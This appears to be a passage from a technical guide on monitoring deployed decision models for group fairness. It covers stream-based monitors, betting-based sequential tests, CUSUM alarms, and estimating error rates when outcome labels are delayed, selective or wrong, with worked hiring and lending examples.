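| FairMon | Any rate or gap the user specifies | As records arrive, or at set intervals | Whichever fields the rule uses |

### How FairMon works

FairMon treats the decision log as a set of streams. An input stream is one field of the log, such as the model's recommendation, which arrives one record at a time. An output stream is a figure the monitor calculates from other streams, such as the share of group B applicants the model recommends. A trigger is a condition that produces a warning when it becomes true.

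Each calculation covers either the whole history or a sliding window, which is a period of fixed length ending now. With a 28-day window updated daily, the monitor adds the newest day's decisions and drops the oldest day's. Suppose the model treats both groups alike for a year and then starts recommending group B 15 percentage points less often. At steady rates, a 28-day window would show a gap of more than ten points 19 days after the change, while a calculation over the whole history would take two years to reach ten points.

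A fairness rule compares conditional probabilities, which here are the shares of each group that the model recommends. Let *R* = 1 mean that the model recommends an applicant, and let *G* be the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires

|P(*R* = 1 | *G* = A) − P(*R* = 1 | *G* = B)| ≤ ε.

In words, the two groups' recommendation rates must differ by no more than ε, the tolerance that the employer chose in advance. With a tolerance of ten points and a 28-day window, the employer could write the rule in FairMon roughly like this:

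`trigger @1d abs(rec.prob(given: b, over: 28d) - rec.prob(given: ¬b, over: 28d)) > 0.1`

Here `@1d` means once a day, `rec` is the recommendation, `b` means the applicant belongs to group B, and `¬b` means the applicant does not. The sign is "greater than" so that the warning appears when the model breaks the rule. An equalized odds rule needed at least five output streams with the researchers' earlier method. A one-line rule is easier for a lawyer or a staff representative to check.

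Early in a window, a few decisions can produce an enormous gap. By Monday noon, the model might have recommended 7 of 12 applicants from group A and none of 3 from group B, a gap of 58 points. FairMon can reduce such swings with a prior, an initial guess at the rate. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, give the formula, which in the employer's case is

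estimated rate = (*r* + γκ)/(*n* + κ).

Here *r* is the number of the group's *n* applicants that the model has recommended, γ is the initial guess, and κ is the confidence in that guess. This is equivalent to adding κ imaginary applicants to each group. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, the Monday estimates become 53% and 44%, and the trigger stays off.

Baumeister and colleagues used these settings to monitor two simulated employers. One accepted half of the men and half of the women, and the monitor gave no warnings. The other accepted half of the men but only a fifth of the women, and the monitor warned continuously from about the 85th time step. That 30-point gap is twice the gap in the example, so it was easier to detect.

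Real applicants eventually outnumber the imaginary ones over the whole history, but they may never do so in a sliding window. One of the employer's positions draws 20 group B applicants a week, fewer than the 24 imaginary ones. With a one-week window, recommendation rates of 60% and 45% would be estimated at about 58% and 48%. The estimated gap is just under ten points, so the trigger would stay off however long those rates continued. The employer should therefore test its settings on simulated applicants first, as Baumeister and colleagues did for university admissions.

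### Moderation decisions on the Google Play Store

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database. Baumeister and colleagues connected FairMon to this database and examined the Google Play Store's entries for December 2025. For each language, they calculated the daily share of decisions that Google had automated.

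The share stayed above 90% all month for content in Italian and English. For German it varied widely, often falling below 80% but coming close to 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that Google may have too few fluent moderators for some languages and rely too heavily on automation. The weekend pattern would fit German-speaking reviewers who work Monday to Friday.

People handled a larger share of the German cases, which is a difference in treatment but does not show who was worse off. A human reviewer might correct a mistake that software would have made, which would favour German content, or might just take longer. The entries don't establish whether any decision was right. German content could also have involved more of the violations that need human judgement, so the gap might be due to the type of case rather than the language. The study reports no daily counts by language, so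 small numbers might account for some of the swings. The language of an app's content also doesn't establish its developer's nationality.

An assessor could look for harm by comparing how often Google reversed its decisions on appeal in each language, or by having fluent reviewers recheck a random sample. The exact rule also needs to be published. The paper's appendix repeats the rule for COMPAS where it should give the one for the language test.

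The test shows that outsiders can monitor a platform without its cooperation, though they depend on what the platform reports. Data volume is an obstacle. Loading one day of Instagram's entries, about 5.5 million records, took nearly two hours. Filtering them first to the roughly 380,000 needed for a rule cut this to eight minutes.

### How monitoring fails in practice

In 2025 NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. It describes what practitioners find difficult, but not how often each problem occurs. Although it concentrates on generative AI, several of the problems would still affect the employer.

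Participants said they could not see inside other companies' applications. If the employer's vendor returns only "recommended" or "not recommended", the employer can calculate an impact ratio but cannot use FairCanary or test another cut-off. It also can't have recruiters reread applications just below the cut-off, which was its plan for a low ratio. The contract should therefore entitle the employer to the score, the threshold and the model version for every decision. Logs are also often split across systems. The vendor may hold the scores while the recruiters' software holds the final decisions, and nobody can join them without a shared applicant key.

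Vendors also release new versions quickly, sometimes without telling customers. Suppose the model recommended 60% of both groups until an unannounced update cut group B's rate to 39%, a ratio of 0.65. The ratio over a four-week window would be 0.91 one week after the update and 0.83 after two weeks, and would fall below 0.8 only in the third week. If the log included the version, the employer could start a new window at the update and see the 0.65 after a week, though it would be based on only 100 group B applicants. If the vendor won't disclose versions, the employer can submit the same stored applications every morning. A sudden change in their scores suggests the model has changed.

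A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. One workshop participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The employer has a plan and a named owner, but it should test both by sending a false alert and timing the response. It should also log every real alert and the action that followed, so that a later assessor can tell whether a month without action had no alerts or ignored ones.

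The log itself puts applicants' privacy at risk. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of activity can identify people even when a record contains no name. For example, a colleague who knows who applied for a job could identify an applicant from a rejection logged at 9.14 on a Tuesday. The employer can reduce the risk by restricting access to the full records and giving the monitor's users only daily counts by position, group and model version. These counts are enough to calculate selection rates, but the employer still has to keep the full records for a limited time in case someone later raises a question that the counts can't answer. If only one person from group B applied for a position on a given day, the count of rejections reveals that person's result, so the employer should combine several days' counts before sharing them.

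## Telling a real disparity from chance while data keep arriving

The employer's monitor can recalculate the gap between groups A and B every week, and each time someone has to decide whether the gap is real. The *z*-test isn't suited to these repeated decisions, because its 1.96 cut-off is meant for a single check.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If the model treats both groups alike and the employer tests each week's new applicants at the 5% level, the employer has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year. It should expect two or three, or 13 if it tests each of its five positions separately.

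Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest week's, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fifty-two weekly checks on a growing sample give a false-alarm chance of about 32%, and that chance rises with further checks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who watches a *p*-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. A trigger that compares each new gap with a fixed limit, like the one for Baumeister and colleagues' FairMon tool, doesn't control this risk either.

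The employer could keep the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5% by allowing each weekly test only 5% divided by 52, which raises the cut-off for *z* from 1.96 to about 3.3. The 15-point gap in the example typically gives a *z* of 2.7 in a week, so the stricter test would miss it nearly three weeks out of four. The employer would also have to decide in advance to stop after 52 checks.

### Testing by betting

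An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often the assessor checks the data. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build such a test from imaginary bets. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is unfair on successive pairs of decisions. If the model is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence of unfairness.

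For the employer, the test works like this:

1. Take the next applicant from each group for the same position.
2. Before looking at the decisions, choose a stake, λ, between −1 and 1. A positive stake bets that the model favours group A.
3. Let *Y*₀ be 1 if the model recommends the group A applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Let *Y*₁ be the same for the group B applicant.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁).
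5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. For 5%, that is 20.

With λ fixed at 0.3, the wealth grows by 30% when the model recommends only the group A applicant and shrinks by 30% when it recommends only the group B applicant. Otherwise it stays the same. If the model is fair, gains and losses are equally likely, so the expected wealth is always 1.

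This is why a fair model rarely triggers the alarm. Suppose 1,000 employers have fair models, each with a sceptic who stops on reaching 20. The sceptics' combined wealth averages 1,000 however long they play, and none of them can fall below zero. If more than 50 of them reached 20 on average, those winners alone would hold more than 1,000 on average, which is impossible. So on average, at most 5% ever reach 20. This is Ville's inequality.

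In the example, the model recommends 60% of group A and 45% of group B. It recommends only the group A applicant in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs, and only the group B applicant in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. Because wealth multiplies, its growth is easiest to follow in logarithms:

average growth per pair = 0.33 × ln 1.3 + 0.18 × ln 0.7 = 0.0224.

Reaching 20 takes ln 20/0.0224, or about 134 pairs. The employer gets 100 applicants from group B each week across all positions, so the alarm would come in the second week. For a single position with 20 group B applicants a week, it would take about seven weeks. By then, about 20 applicants from group B would have missed out on a recommendation because of the gap.

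These times assume average luck. Across all positions, the alarm would come within the first week almost half the time and within two weeks about four times out of five. The gap measured when the alarm sounds will tend to overstate the true gap, because a run of unusually bad decisions triggers the alarm earlier.

A stake of 0.3 is nearly ideal for this gap. With 0.1, the alarm would take about 240 pairs, and with 0.6 the sceptic would usually go broke even though the model is unfair. Nobody knows the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and adjust it after every pair, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. Each stake may depend on all earlier results but not on the next pair. Chugg and colleagues also prove that the expected delay grows roughly with one over the square of the gap. If group B's rate were 52.5%, half as far from group A's, even the best fixed stake would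 need about 525 pairs.

Pairing also leaves three of every four group A applicants unused, because the employer has four of them for every applicant from group B. Chugg and colleagues suggest betting on the average for whichever group has accumulated extra applicants. Comparing each group B applicant with the average of four from group A would cut the wait from 134 group B applicants to about 97.

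To watch all five positions separately with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the employer can run five bets and raise the alarm level to 5/0.05, or 100. One position would then need about 206 pairs, or ten weeks. That is slow, but it keeps opposite gaps in different jobs from canceling out.

### How betting compares with repeated ordinary tests

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. They used data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance, and repeated the permutation test on successive batches until it found a gap. One version used the same significance level for every batch, and the other halved the level each time to keep the total risk of a false alarm below α.

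The uncorrected version raised far too many false alarms and was only occasionally faster than betting, when its false-alarm rate was very high. The corrected version was too conservative and slower than betting. Betting stayed within its guaranteed false-alarm rate, and for any given rate it was almost always the fastest. The guarantee also held when the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, and when they deliberately sampled some regions more than others and reweighted the results, although the reweighted test took longer.

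The comparison gives good reason not to reuse a one-off test. It doesn't show that betting is the best sequential method, because it included no other sequential tests. The paper also reports the gap in the census data as about 1.1, which is impossible for a difference between two rates, so that result is weak evidence of how quickly betting detects a gap of a known size.

If the sceptic has to stop early with a wealth of, say, 8, the method optionally allows a single random draw that raises the alarm with probability 8/20. The 5% guarantee still holds, but this step is harder to recommend because an employer would struggle to explain why a random draw had decided whether its model was flagged as biased.

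### Testing against a tolerated gap

With enough data, a test for any gap at all will flag a gap of half a percentage point. Chugg and colleagues therefore give a version with a tolerance, ε. The sceptic splits the starting money between two bets, one in each direction:

1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁ − ε) and 1 + λ(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ − ε).

The alarm sounds if either bet multiplies its starting money by 2/α, which is 40 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The range printed in the paper allows negative stakes, but the stake must never be negative here, because a negative stake would make money from a gap smaller than the tolerance.

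The delay now depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. If the employer tolerates a 10-point gap, only 5 of its 15 points count, and the alarm takes about 1,450 pairs to trigger, or more than 14 weeks across all positions.

The same approach can test the four-fifths rule. A multiplier of 1 + λ(0.8*Y*₀ − *Y*₁) averages more than 1 only if the true impact ratio is below 0.8. The employer's ratio is 0.75, so close to the limit that the test would need about 2,700 pairs, or half a year of applicants for all five positions. The employer's four-week threshold can therefore prompt an investigation long before this test could confirm a breach.

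A betting test can show that a model's gap exceeds the tolerance, but not that the gap is within it. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that can do both. After each query, the auditor calculates whether the results fit a gap above the tolerance better than a gap within it. The audit stops when the evidence for either is strong enough, or ends as inconclusive after at most 4,000 queries.

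The method was tested on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of 5 points between men and women. Auditing a model with a 17-point gap took about 200 queries on average. With a 9-point gap, it took about 2,400, and more than a quarter of the audits were inconclusive. Using raw scores reduced the 2,400 to about 700, but those audits tested for a gap in average scores rather than in decisions. The method's stopping limits have no exact guarantee, and in one setting, two of 20 audits wrongly found that a model exceeded the tolerance.

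### CUSUM: adding up small excesses

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an older method from industrial quality control. It keeps a running score of how far the gap has exceeded a tolerance:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this window's gap − tolerance).

An alarm sounds when the score passes a set level. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used a tolerance of 0.11 and an alarm level of 0.10 in a study of eight domains. With these settings, a steady gap of 0.15 exceeds the tolerance by 0.04 in each window, so the score rises from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.12 and triggers the alarm at the third window. If the gap is 0.15 for only one window and then drops to 0.05, the score returns to zero.

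An alarm can result from a change in the people a model is used on, even if the model stays the same. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used CUSUM to monitor a model's sensitivity, the share of suspicious mammograms that it flagged. They simulated 200 batches of 1,000 images without changing the model. Halfway through, they raised the share of images from a group that the model served poorly, such as patients aged 80 or over, by 30 percentage points. CUSUM detected the fall in overall sensitivity quickly, with a few early false alarms, but a smaller shift would have been harder to detect.

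In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compared alarm levels by simulating hospital models for 16 diseases, each in three artificial populations. They monitored the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with public insurance or none, in windows of 1,200 patients. They set the alarm level at a multiple of the gap's normal variation, measured over eight initial windows. At four times that variation, CUSUM caught 41 of 48 simulated shifts and averaged one false alarm every 10 windows. At eight times, it caught 38 and averaged one false alarm every 52 windows, but the average delay for the shifts it caught rose from 1.5 windows to 2.9.

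At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three artificial populations, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The population with the noisiest initial data got the highest alarm level, which made its shifts easier to miss. Three populations are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the explanation is plausible because eight windows give only a rough estimate of normal variation. The employer should therefore set its alarm level from its own records rather than use a vendor's default, and review it if the applicant pool changes.

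### What CUSUM and betting guarantee

If a model is fair, a betting test run at the 5% level has at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. CUSUM, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm on noisy data, and the assessor can control only the average time until it does.

The difference is clearest when the true gap is just within the tolerance. Suppose the employer tolerates 10 points and the true gap across all positions is exactly 10. CUSUM with the settings above would raise an alarm after about 13 weeks on average, while the betting test would have at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. CUSUM's guarantee is weaker, but it would detect the 15-point gap in about three weeks, whereas the betting test with a 10-point tolerance would need more than 14.

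CUSUM also works better when a model changes after a long fair period, because its score can't fall below zero. A sceptic with a fixed stake of 0.3 would lose almost everything in a fair year and then need more than another year of the 15-point gap to reach 20. Chugg and colleagues' adjustable stake shrinks when there is nothing to win, which limits the loss. They prove a bound on how long an alarm takes after a change, but only up to a constant factor that also applies to the fair period, so a long fair period could still mean a long delay.

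Restarting the bet solves this problem, but each new bet brings its own chance of a false alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) borrows restarts from the theory of change detection to monitor credit-risk models. The employer could start a new bet every quarter and after every known update. With four bets a year, the employer would need an alarm level of 80 instead of 20 to keep the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%.

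### Being right once and being right throughout

An interval around an estimate raises the same issue as an alarm. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish pointwise from uniform guarantees. A pointwise guarantee of 95% means that the interval at any one moment has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value. A uniform guarantee of 95% means that there is at least a 95% chance that every interval the monitor ever reports contains the true value. A monitor with only a pointwise guarantee will almost surely be wrong at some point if it runs forever.

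For a recommendation rate that never changes, with *t* applicants so far and an error probability of δ, the margins on either side of the estimate are

pointwise: √[ln(2/δ)/(2*t*)]

uniform: √[1.1 × (2 ln(π ln *t*/√6) + ln(2/δ))/*t*].

After 1,000 applicants from group B, the 95% margin is 4 percentage points with the pointwise formula and 9 with the uniform one. The uniform interval needs about five times as many applicants to be as narrow.

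A pointwise interval is good enough for an annual report with a fixed date. If managers watch a dashboard and act whenever a figure looks bad, the employer needs a uniform interval. Both are quick to compute. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors of both types for simulated bank lending and college admissions, and each update took less than a millisecond.

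### Why no monitor can predict long-run fairness

A monitor can report exactly what a model has done so far, because that only requires counting, but it can't predict what the model will do in the long run without assumptions about how the model can change. Cano and colleagues prove this with two example systems. One rejects everybody forever, and the other rejects everybody until some unknown day and accepts everybody afterwards. Their records are identical until that day, so no amount of data collected before then can distinguish them.

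The employer faces a similar problem whenever its vendor can change the model. Even after a year of equal recommendation rates, an update could halve the rate for group B.

| What the assessor assumes | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The rates in decisions already made |
| The underlying rates never change | Current, average and long-run rates |
| The system moves between visible conditions with fixed probabilities | Rates over a limited future period |
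| The system moves between hidden conditions, has settled into its long-run pattern, and forgets its past within a known time | Long-run rates |
| Each decision shifts the underlying rate by a known amount | The current rate and its average so far |

A wrong assumption can produce an estimate that is precise but wrong. Suppose a lender's approval rate switches between 90% and 10%, staying at each for a long time, and averages 50%. A monitor that assumes a constant rate and has data only from a 90% period could report a long-run rate of 90% with a very narrow interval. For the employer, assuming a constant rate is safer within one logged version of the model than across several.

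### Updated models and adaptive audits

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies what an auditor can establish about a model that its owner plans to replace. The auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the models the owner might switch to. In a "weak" audit, the auditor finds one permitted replacement with the same demographic parity difference as the current model, and in a "strong" audit, all such replacements.

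They prove that both audits are possible, given enough data, when the list of permitted models is finite. For some infinite families, no amount of data is enough. For weak audits, the amount of data needed depends on the SP dimension, their measure of the family's complexity, and the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct the current model. A vendor that commits to a short list of possible versions is therefore easier to audit than one that reserves the right to change anything.

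In practice, the test requires the vendor to disclose the list, and an update can pass without being fair. If the employer's model has a 15-point gap, a replacement with the same gap would pass.

Zhou and colleagues address audits that change as they go along. Auditors of generative AI often run only 10 to 50 test cases and choose each one based on earlier results. Testing by betting allows this, unlike an ordinary test, provided that the auditor places each bet before seeing the result.

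Suppose an auditor is testing whether any sizeable group gets correct answers less than 90% of the time, and suspects that the true figure for some group is 60%. In the simplest version, each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Three wrong answers in five tests raise it to about 28, past the alarm level of 20, even if the auditor switched groups along the way. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, such audits sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

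A passed audit supports a narrower conclusion than a failed one. Zhou and colleagues separately test the hypothesis that a particular auditor's strategy will eventually find a failure. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the strategy didn't work. The result is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually have found any failure that existed. They warn against broad claims of robustness based on weak auditors.

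### Setting the window, tolerance and false-alarm rate

The employer should fix all three in advance, as with the threshold for the impact ratio. It can judge each by how many people the model can harm before the alarm sounds.

Betting needs no window because it updates after every pair. For CUSUM, a shorter window triggers the alarm earlier but makes the measured gap noisier. With the settings above, a steady 15-point gap triggers the alarm after three weeks with weekly windows and after 12 weeks with four-week windows. For a single position, however, chance typically moves the weekly gap by about 12 points, and even a fair model would set off a false alarm every few months. Raising the alarm level is a better way to reduce false alarms than lengthening the window. The table gives approximate averages for one position with weekly windows, counting only gaps against group B.

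| CUSUM alarm level | Time between false alarms if the model is fair | Delay in detecting a 15-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 0.20 | 85 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 0.30 | 7 years | 7 weeks |

With five positions, false alarms would come five times as often.

The choice of tolerance adds the most to the amount of data needed. The next table uses betting in both directions, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a nearly ideal stake for each row.

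| Tolerated gap | Pairs before the alarm | All positions | One position | Group B applicants who miss a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 25 |
| 5 points | 370 | 4 weeks | 18 weeks | 55 |
| 10 points | 1,450 | 15 weeks | 73 weeks | 220 |

An employer that would act on a 15-point gap should not set a tolerance of 10 points just because 0.1 is a common default. It could test for any gap at all and then use the gap's estimated size to decide what to do.

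A stricter false-alarm rate adds much less delay. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% raises the alarm level for a one-directional bet from 20 to 100, but lengthens the wait only from 134 pairs to about 206. The right rate depends on how the employer responds to an alarm. If recruiters only spend an afternoon rereading applications, the employer can tolerate a false alarm every few months and should use a sensitive CUSUM. Suspending the model is more disruptive, so the employer could reserve it for a betting alarm at 1%, unless the harm is too serious to wait.

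## Measuring error when outcomes arrive late or never

The employer can test its selection rates every week because the model's recommendations are available immediately. To test equalized odds, which compares the model's error rates between groups, it also needs outcome labels. These labels can be delayed, such as when a loan takes years to default. They can be selective, such as when a lender sees repayment only from the people it accepted. They can also be wrong because they record something other than what matters, such as a patient's costs instead of the patient's illness.

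### Delayed labels

Customers usually report fraudulent card charges within days or weeks, but clinical outcomes can take months or years to appear. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated how such a delay affects a monitor. They trained a model on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental health condition. The model relied heavily on whether people said their condition interfered with their work. They then generated artificial data in which this answer gradually became a weaker sign of treatment, as might happen if workers lost faith in professional help. This is a form of drift, a change over time in the people assessed, the model or the link between inputs and outcomes.

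Over 20 steps, the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to 69%. A detector gave an alert if this share dropped more than 5 points below its starting level. The first alert came at step 6, about ten days in, with instant labels, and at step 10 with a one-week delay. With delays of a month or a year, the detector never gave an alert.

The results for the longer delays partly reflect the length of the simulation, which covered only about 33 days. With a year's delay, the detector received no labels, and with a month's delay, it received only labels from the first few steps, when the model still worked well. In a longer simulation with a month's delay, the alert would have come after about 40 days, when the model would have assessed about 12,000 people at the simulated rate of 300 a day. With a year's delay, the alert would have come after just over a year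 and more than 110,000 people, compared with about 3,000 people with instant labels.

Lafrance and colleagues ran several detectors for changes in input data, but none gave a reliable warning, because the workers' answers had stayed the same and only their meaning had changed. Solozobov got a similar result with about 590,000 transactions. Monitors that didn't use fraud labels caught every simulated change in the mix of transactions, but they missed the change when the transactions looked the same and different ones were fraudulent.

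Delay can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose 12% of borrowers in each group eventually default, with defaults spread evenly over three years. If group A's loans are three years old and group B's are one year old, the lender has seen 12% of group A default but only 4% of group B. The lender should compare the groups using loans of the same age.

### Estimating errors from the model's own scores

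Confidence-based performance estimation gives an estimate of a model's errors before the labels arrive. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, set out the method. For a lender whose model scores each applicant's chance of repaying, it works like this:

1. Use old loans with known outcomes to calibrate the scores, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay.
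2. For each new applicant the model accepts, count the score as part of a correct acceptance and the remainder as part of a wrong one. A score of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the first total and 0.1 to the second.
3. For each applicant the model rejects, count the score as part of a wrong rejection and the remainder as part of a correct one.
4. Add up the totals for each group and calculate its error rates.

Suppose five applicants from one group score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the model accepts those above 0.5. The expected number of correct acceptances is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, and the expected number of wrong rejections is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The estimated true positive rate is therefore 2.4/(2.4 + 0.6), or 80%. The expected number of wrong acceptances is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the expected number of correct rejections is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the estimated false positive rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.4),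 or 30%.

The estimate comes entirely from the scores, so it fails when they are no longer calibrated. If people with scores of 0.4 and 0.2 started repaying 80% and 60% of the time, the true positive rate would fall to 2.4/3.8, or 63%, but the estimate would stay at 80%.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets, each of which included cases from a setting the model had not been trained on. For seven datasets, the average estimate of accuracy in the new setting was within about 6 percentage points of the true accuracy. The exception was the dataset from ASSISTments, an online tutoring service. In its new setting, the model's calibration error rose from 0.3 to 31.9 percentage points and its accuracy fell from 94% to 59%, but the method would have reported an accuracy of about 90%.

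Estimates of the true positive rate were also less stable than estimates of accuracy. Across batches of 500 predictions, their errors typically varied by 4 to 7 points either way, compared with about 1 point for accuracy. An assessor comparing small groups would have far fewer than 500 predictions for each.

The method may be least reliable for the people a model serves worst. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) added white bars to chest X-rays, mostly those of patients with fluid around the lungs, so that the model would learn to rely on the bars. The model did much worse on images that broke this pattern, and the estimates captured only part of the decline. The images differed in an artificial mark rather than the patients' race or sex, but if the same thing happened with a demographic minority,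 the estimates would understate the gap between groups. The estimates also became unreliable when the condition was more or less common than before.

Some causes of poor calibration can be fixed. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones before calibrating. Across 959 combinations of model and dataset from the US census, this cut the average error in estimated accuracy by about 10% compared with calibrating without the weights. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each predicted class separately, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. For similar reasons, an assessor should check calibration separately for each demographic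 group.

Neither improvement helps when the link between inputs and outcomes changes. If a town's largest employer is about to close, applicants there may report the same incomes and credit histories as before but default more often. No calculation based on their applications alone can reveal this.

### Selective labels

A lender can calibrate its scores only against loans it made, so it never finds out whether the low scores of rejected applicants were accurate. Suppose it assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in each group would repay a loan.

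| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 40 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 6 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Rejected | 40 | 60 |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 6 | 24 |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 54 of 60, or 90% | 36 of 60, or 60% |

The lender can see only the first three rows. Its borrowers default at the same rate in both groups, so its decisions look equally accurate for both. It can't see that it rejected 24 applicants from group B who would have repaid, but only 6 from group A.

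The true positive rate calculated from accepted applicants alone would be 100% for both groups, because everyone in the calculation got a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap between groups measured this way is always zero, however large the real gap is.

The selection rates, 60% and 40%, differ, but they don't show whether the difference is justified. If only 4 of group B's rejected applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate would be 90% in both groups, and the lender's records would be the same.

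A lender might instead predict what the rejected applicants would have done. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting error in a group's estimated repayment rate is

share of the group rejected × average prediction error among those rejected.

If the lender predicted that only 6 of group B's 60 rejected applicants would have repaid, the error would be 0.6 × (−0.3), or −18 points. The estimated true positive rate would be 36 of 42, or 86%, and most of the 30-point gap would disappear. The same prediction error distorts the estimate more for the group that the lender rejects more often.

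In the real consumer loan data examined in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), only funded loans had a recorded outcome. People from disadvantaged areas made up 21.7% of applications but 19.7% of funded loans. The researchers had to simulate outcomes to test their methods on all applicants. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues that an assessor should at least measure fairness among the people on whom an organisation uses its model. For a lender, that includes everyone it rejects.

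### Learning about rejected applicants

The most direct way to learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid is to accept some of them at random. Suppose the lender rejects 600 of 1,000 applicants from group B and then lends to 60 of those 600, chosen at random. If 24 repay, the lender can estimate with 95% confidence that between 28% and 52% of all the rejected applicants would have repaid. Group B's true positive rate would then be between 53% and 68%. The lender would need a similar sample from group A for comparison.

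If each default costs the lender $5,000 and each repaid loan earns $1,000, those 60 loans lose $156,000. Choosing only borderline applicants should cost less, because fewer of them are likely to default, but the lender then learns nothing about people far below the cut-off. Defaulting can also leave borrowers with debts and a damaged credit record, so the lender should tell them about the trial and limit loan sizes.

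Random acceptance is easier to defend when it does the person little harm. The employer in the example could interview five randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group every week, without telling the interviewers which candidates the model had rejected. This would take some staff time, but after ten weeks the employer would have 50 interviews from each group. The interviews would show whether recruiters rated these people highly, though not how well they would have done the job.

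When a model selects people for a burden, the sample has to come from people it would not select, as in the IRS's random audits. A city could do the same to find errors that its welfare model misses, but it would have to investigate people it had no reason to suspect.

When people make the decisions, differences in how strict they are can replace an experiment. Suppose a lender assigns applications to its loan officers at random. Out of 100 group B applicants each, a strict officer accepts 40, of whom 4 default, and a lenient officer accepts 60, of whom 12 default. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, then 8 of the 20 extra borrowers default and 60% repay. The comparison fails if officers choose their own cases or disagree about which applicants are most likely to repay. It is also impossible if one model makes every decision, because there are no differences in strictness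 to compare.

An assessor can also calculate bounds on each group's true positive rate without new data. If none of group B's 60 rejected applicants would have repaid, its rate is 100%. If all of them would have, the rate is 36 of 96, or 38%. The range for group A is 57% to 100%, so the ranges overlap too much to tell which group the lender treats worse.

| Remedy | Cost | Ethical concern | Whose outcomes stay unknown |
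|---|---|---|---|
| Random acceptance | Defaults or staff time | Some people take on loans they can't repay | Anyone outside the range sampled |
| Differences between reviewers | Analysis | Similar applicants already get different decisions, depending on the reviewer | People whom every reviewer rejects |
| Bounds | Almost nothing | A wide range can become an excuse to do nothing | Everyone rejected |

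It makes sense to start with the bounds, then compare reviewers if the organisation assigns cases more or less at random. Random acceptance provides the best evidence and is probably justified for interviews and small loans. It would be much harder to justify for decisions like discharging a patient from hospital, where a mistake could be fatal.

### Wrong labels

Labels can arrive on time for every case and still measure the wrong thing. The US health algorithm that Ragnedda and Ruiu describe predicted patients' costs, although its purpose was to find the patients who most needed extra care.

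Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other, who has more trouble getting appointments, will cost $7,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly makes no errors, but a programme that admits only patients with predicted costs above $8,000 will turn the second patient away.

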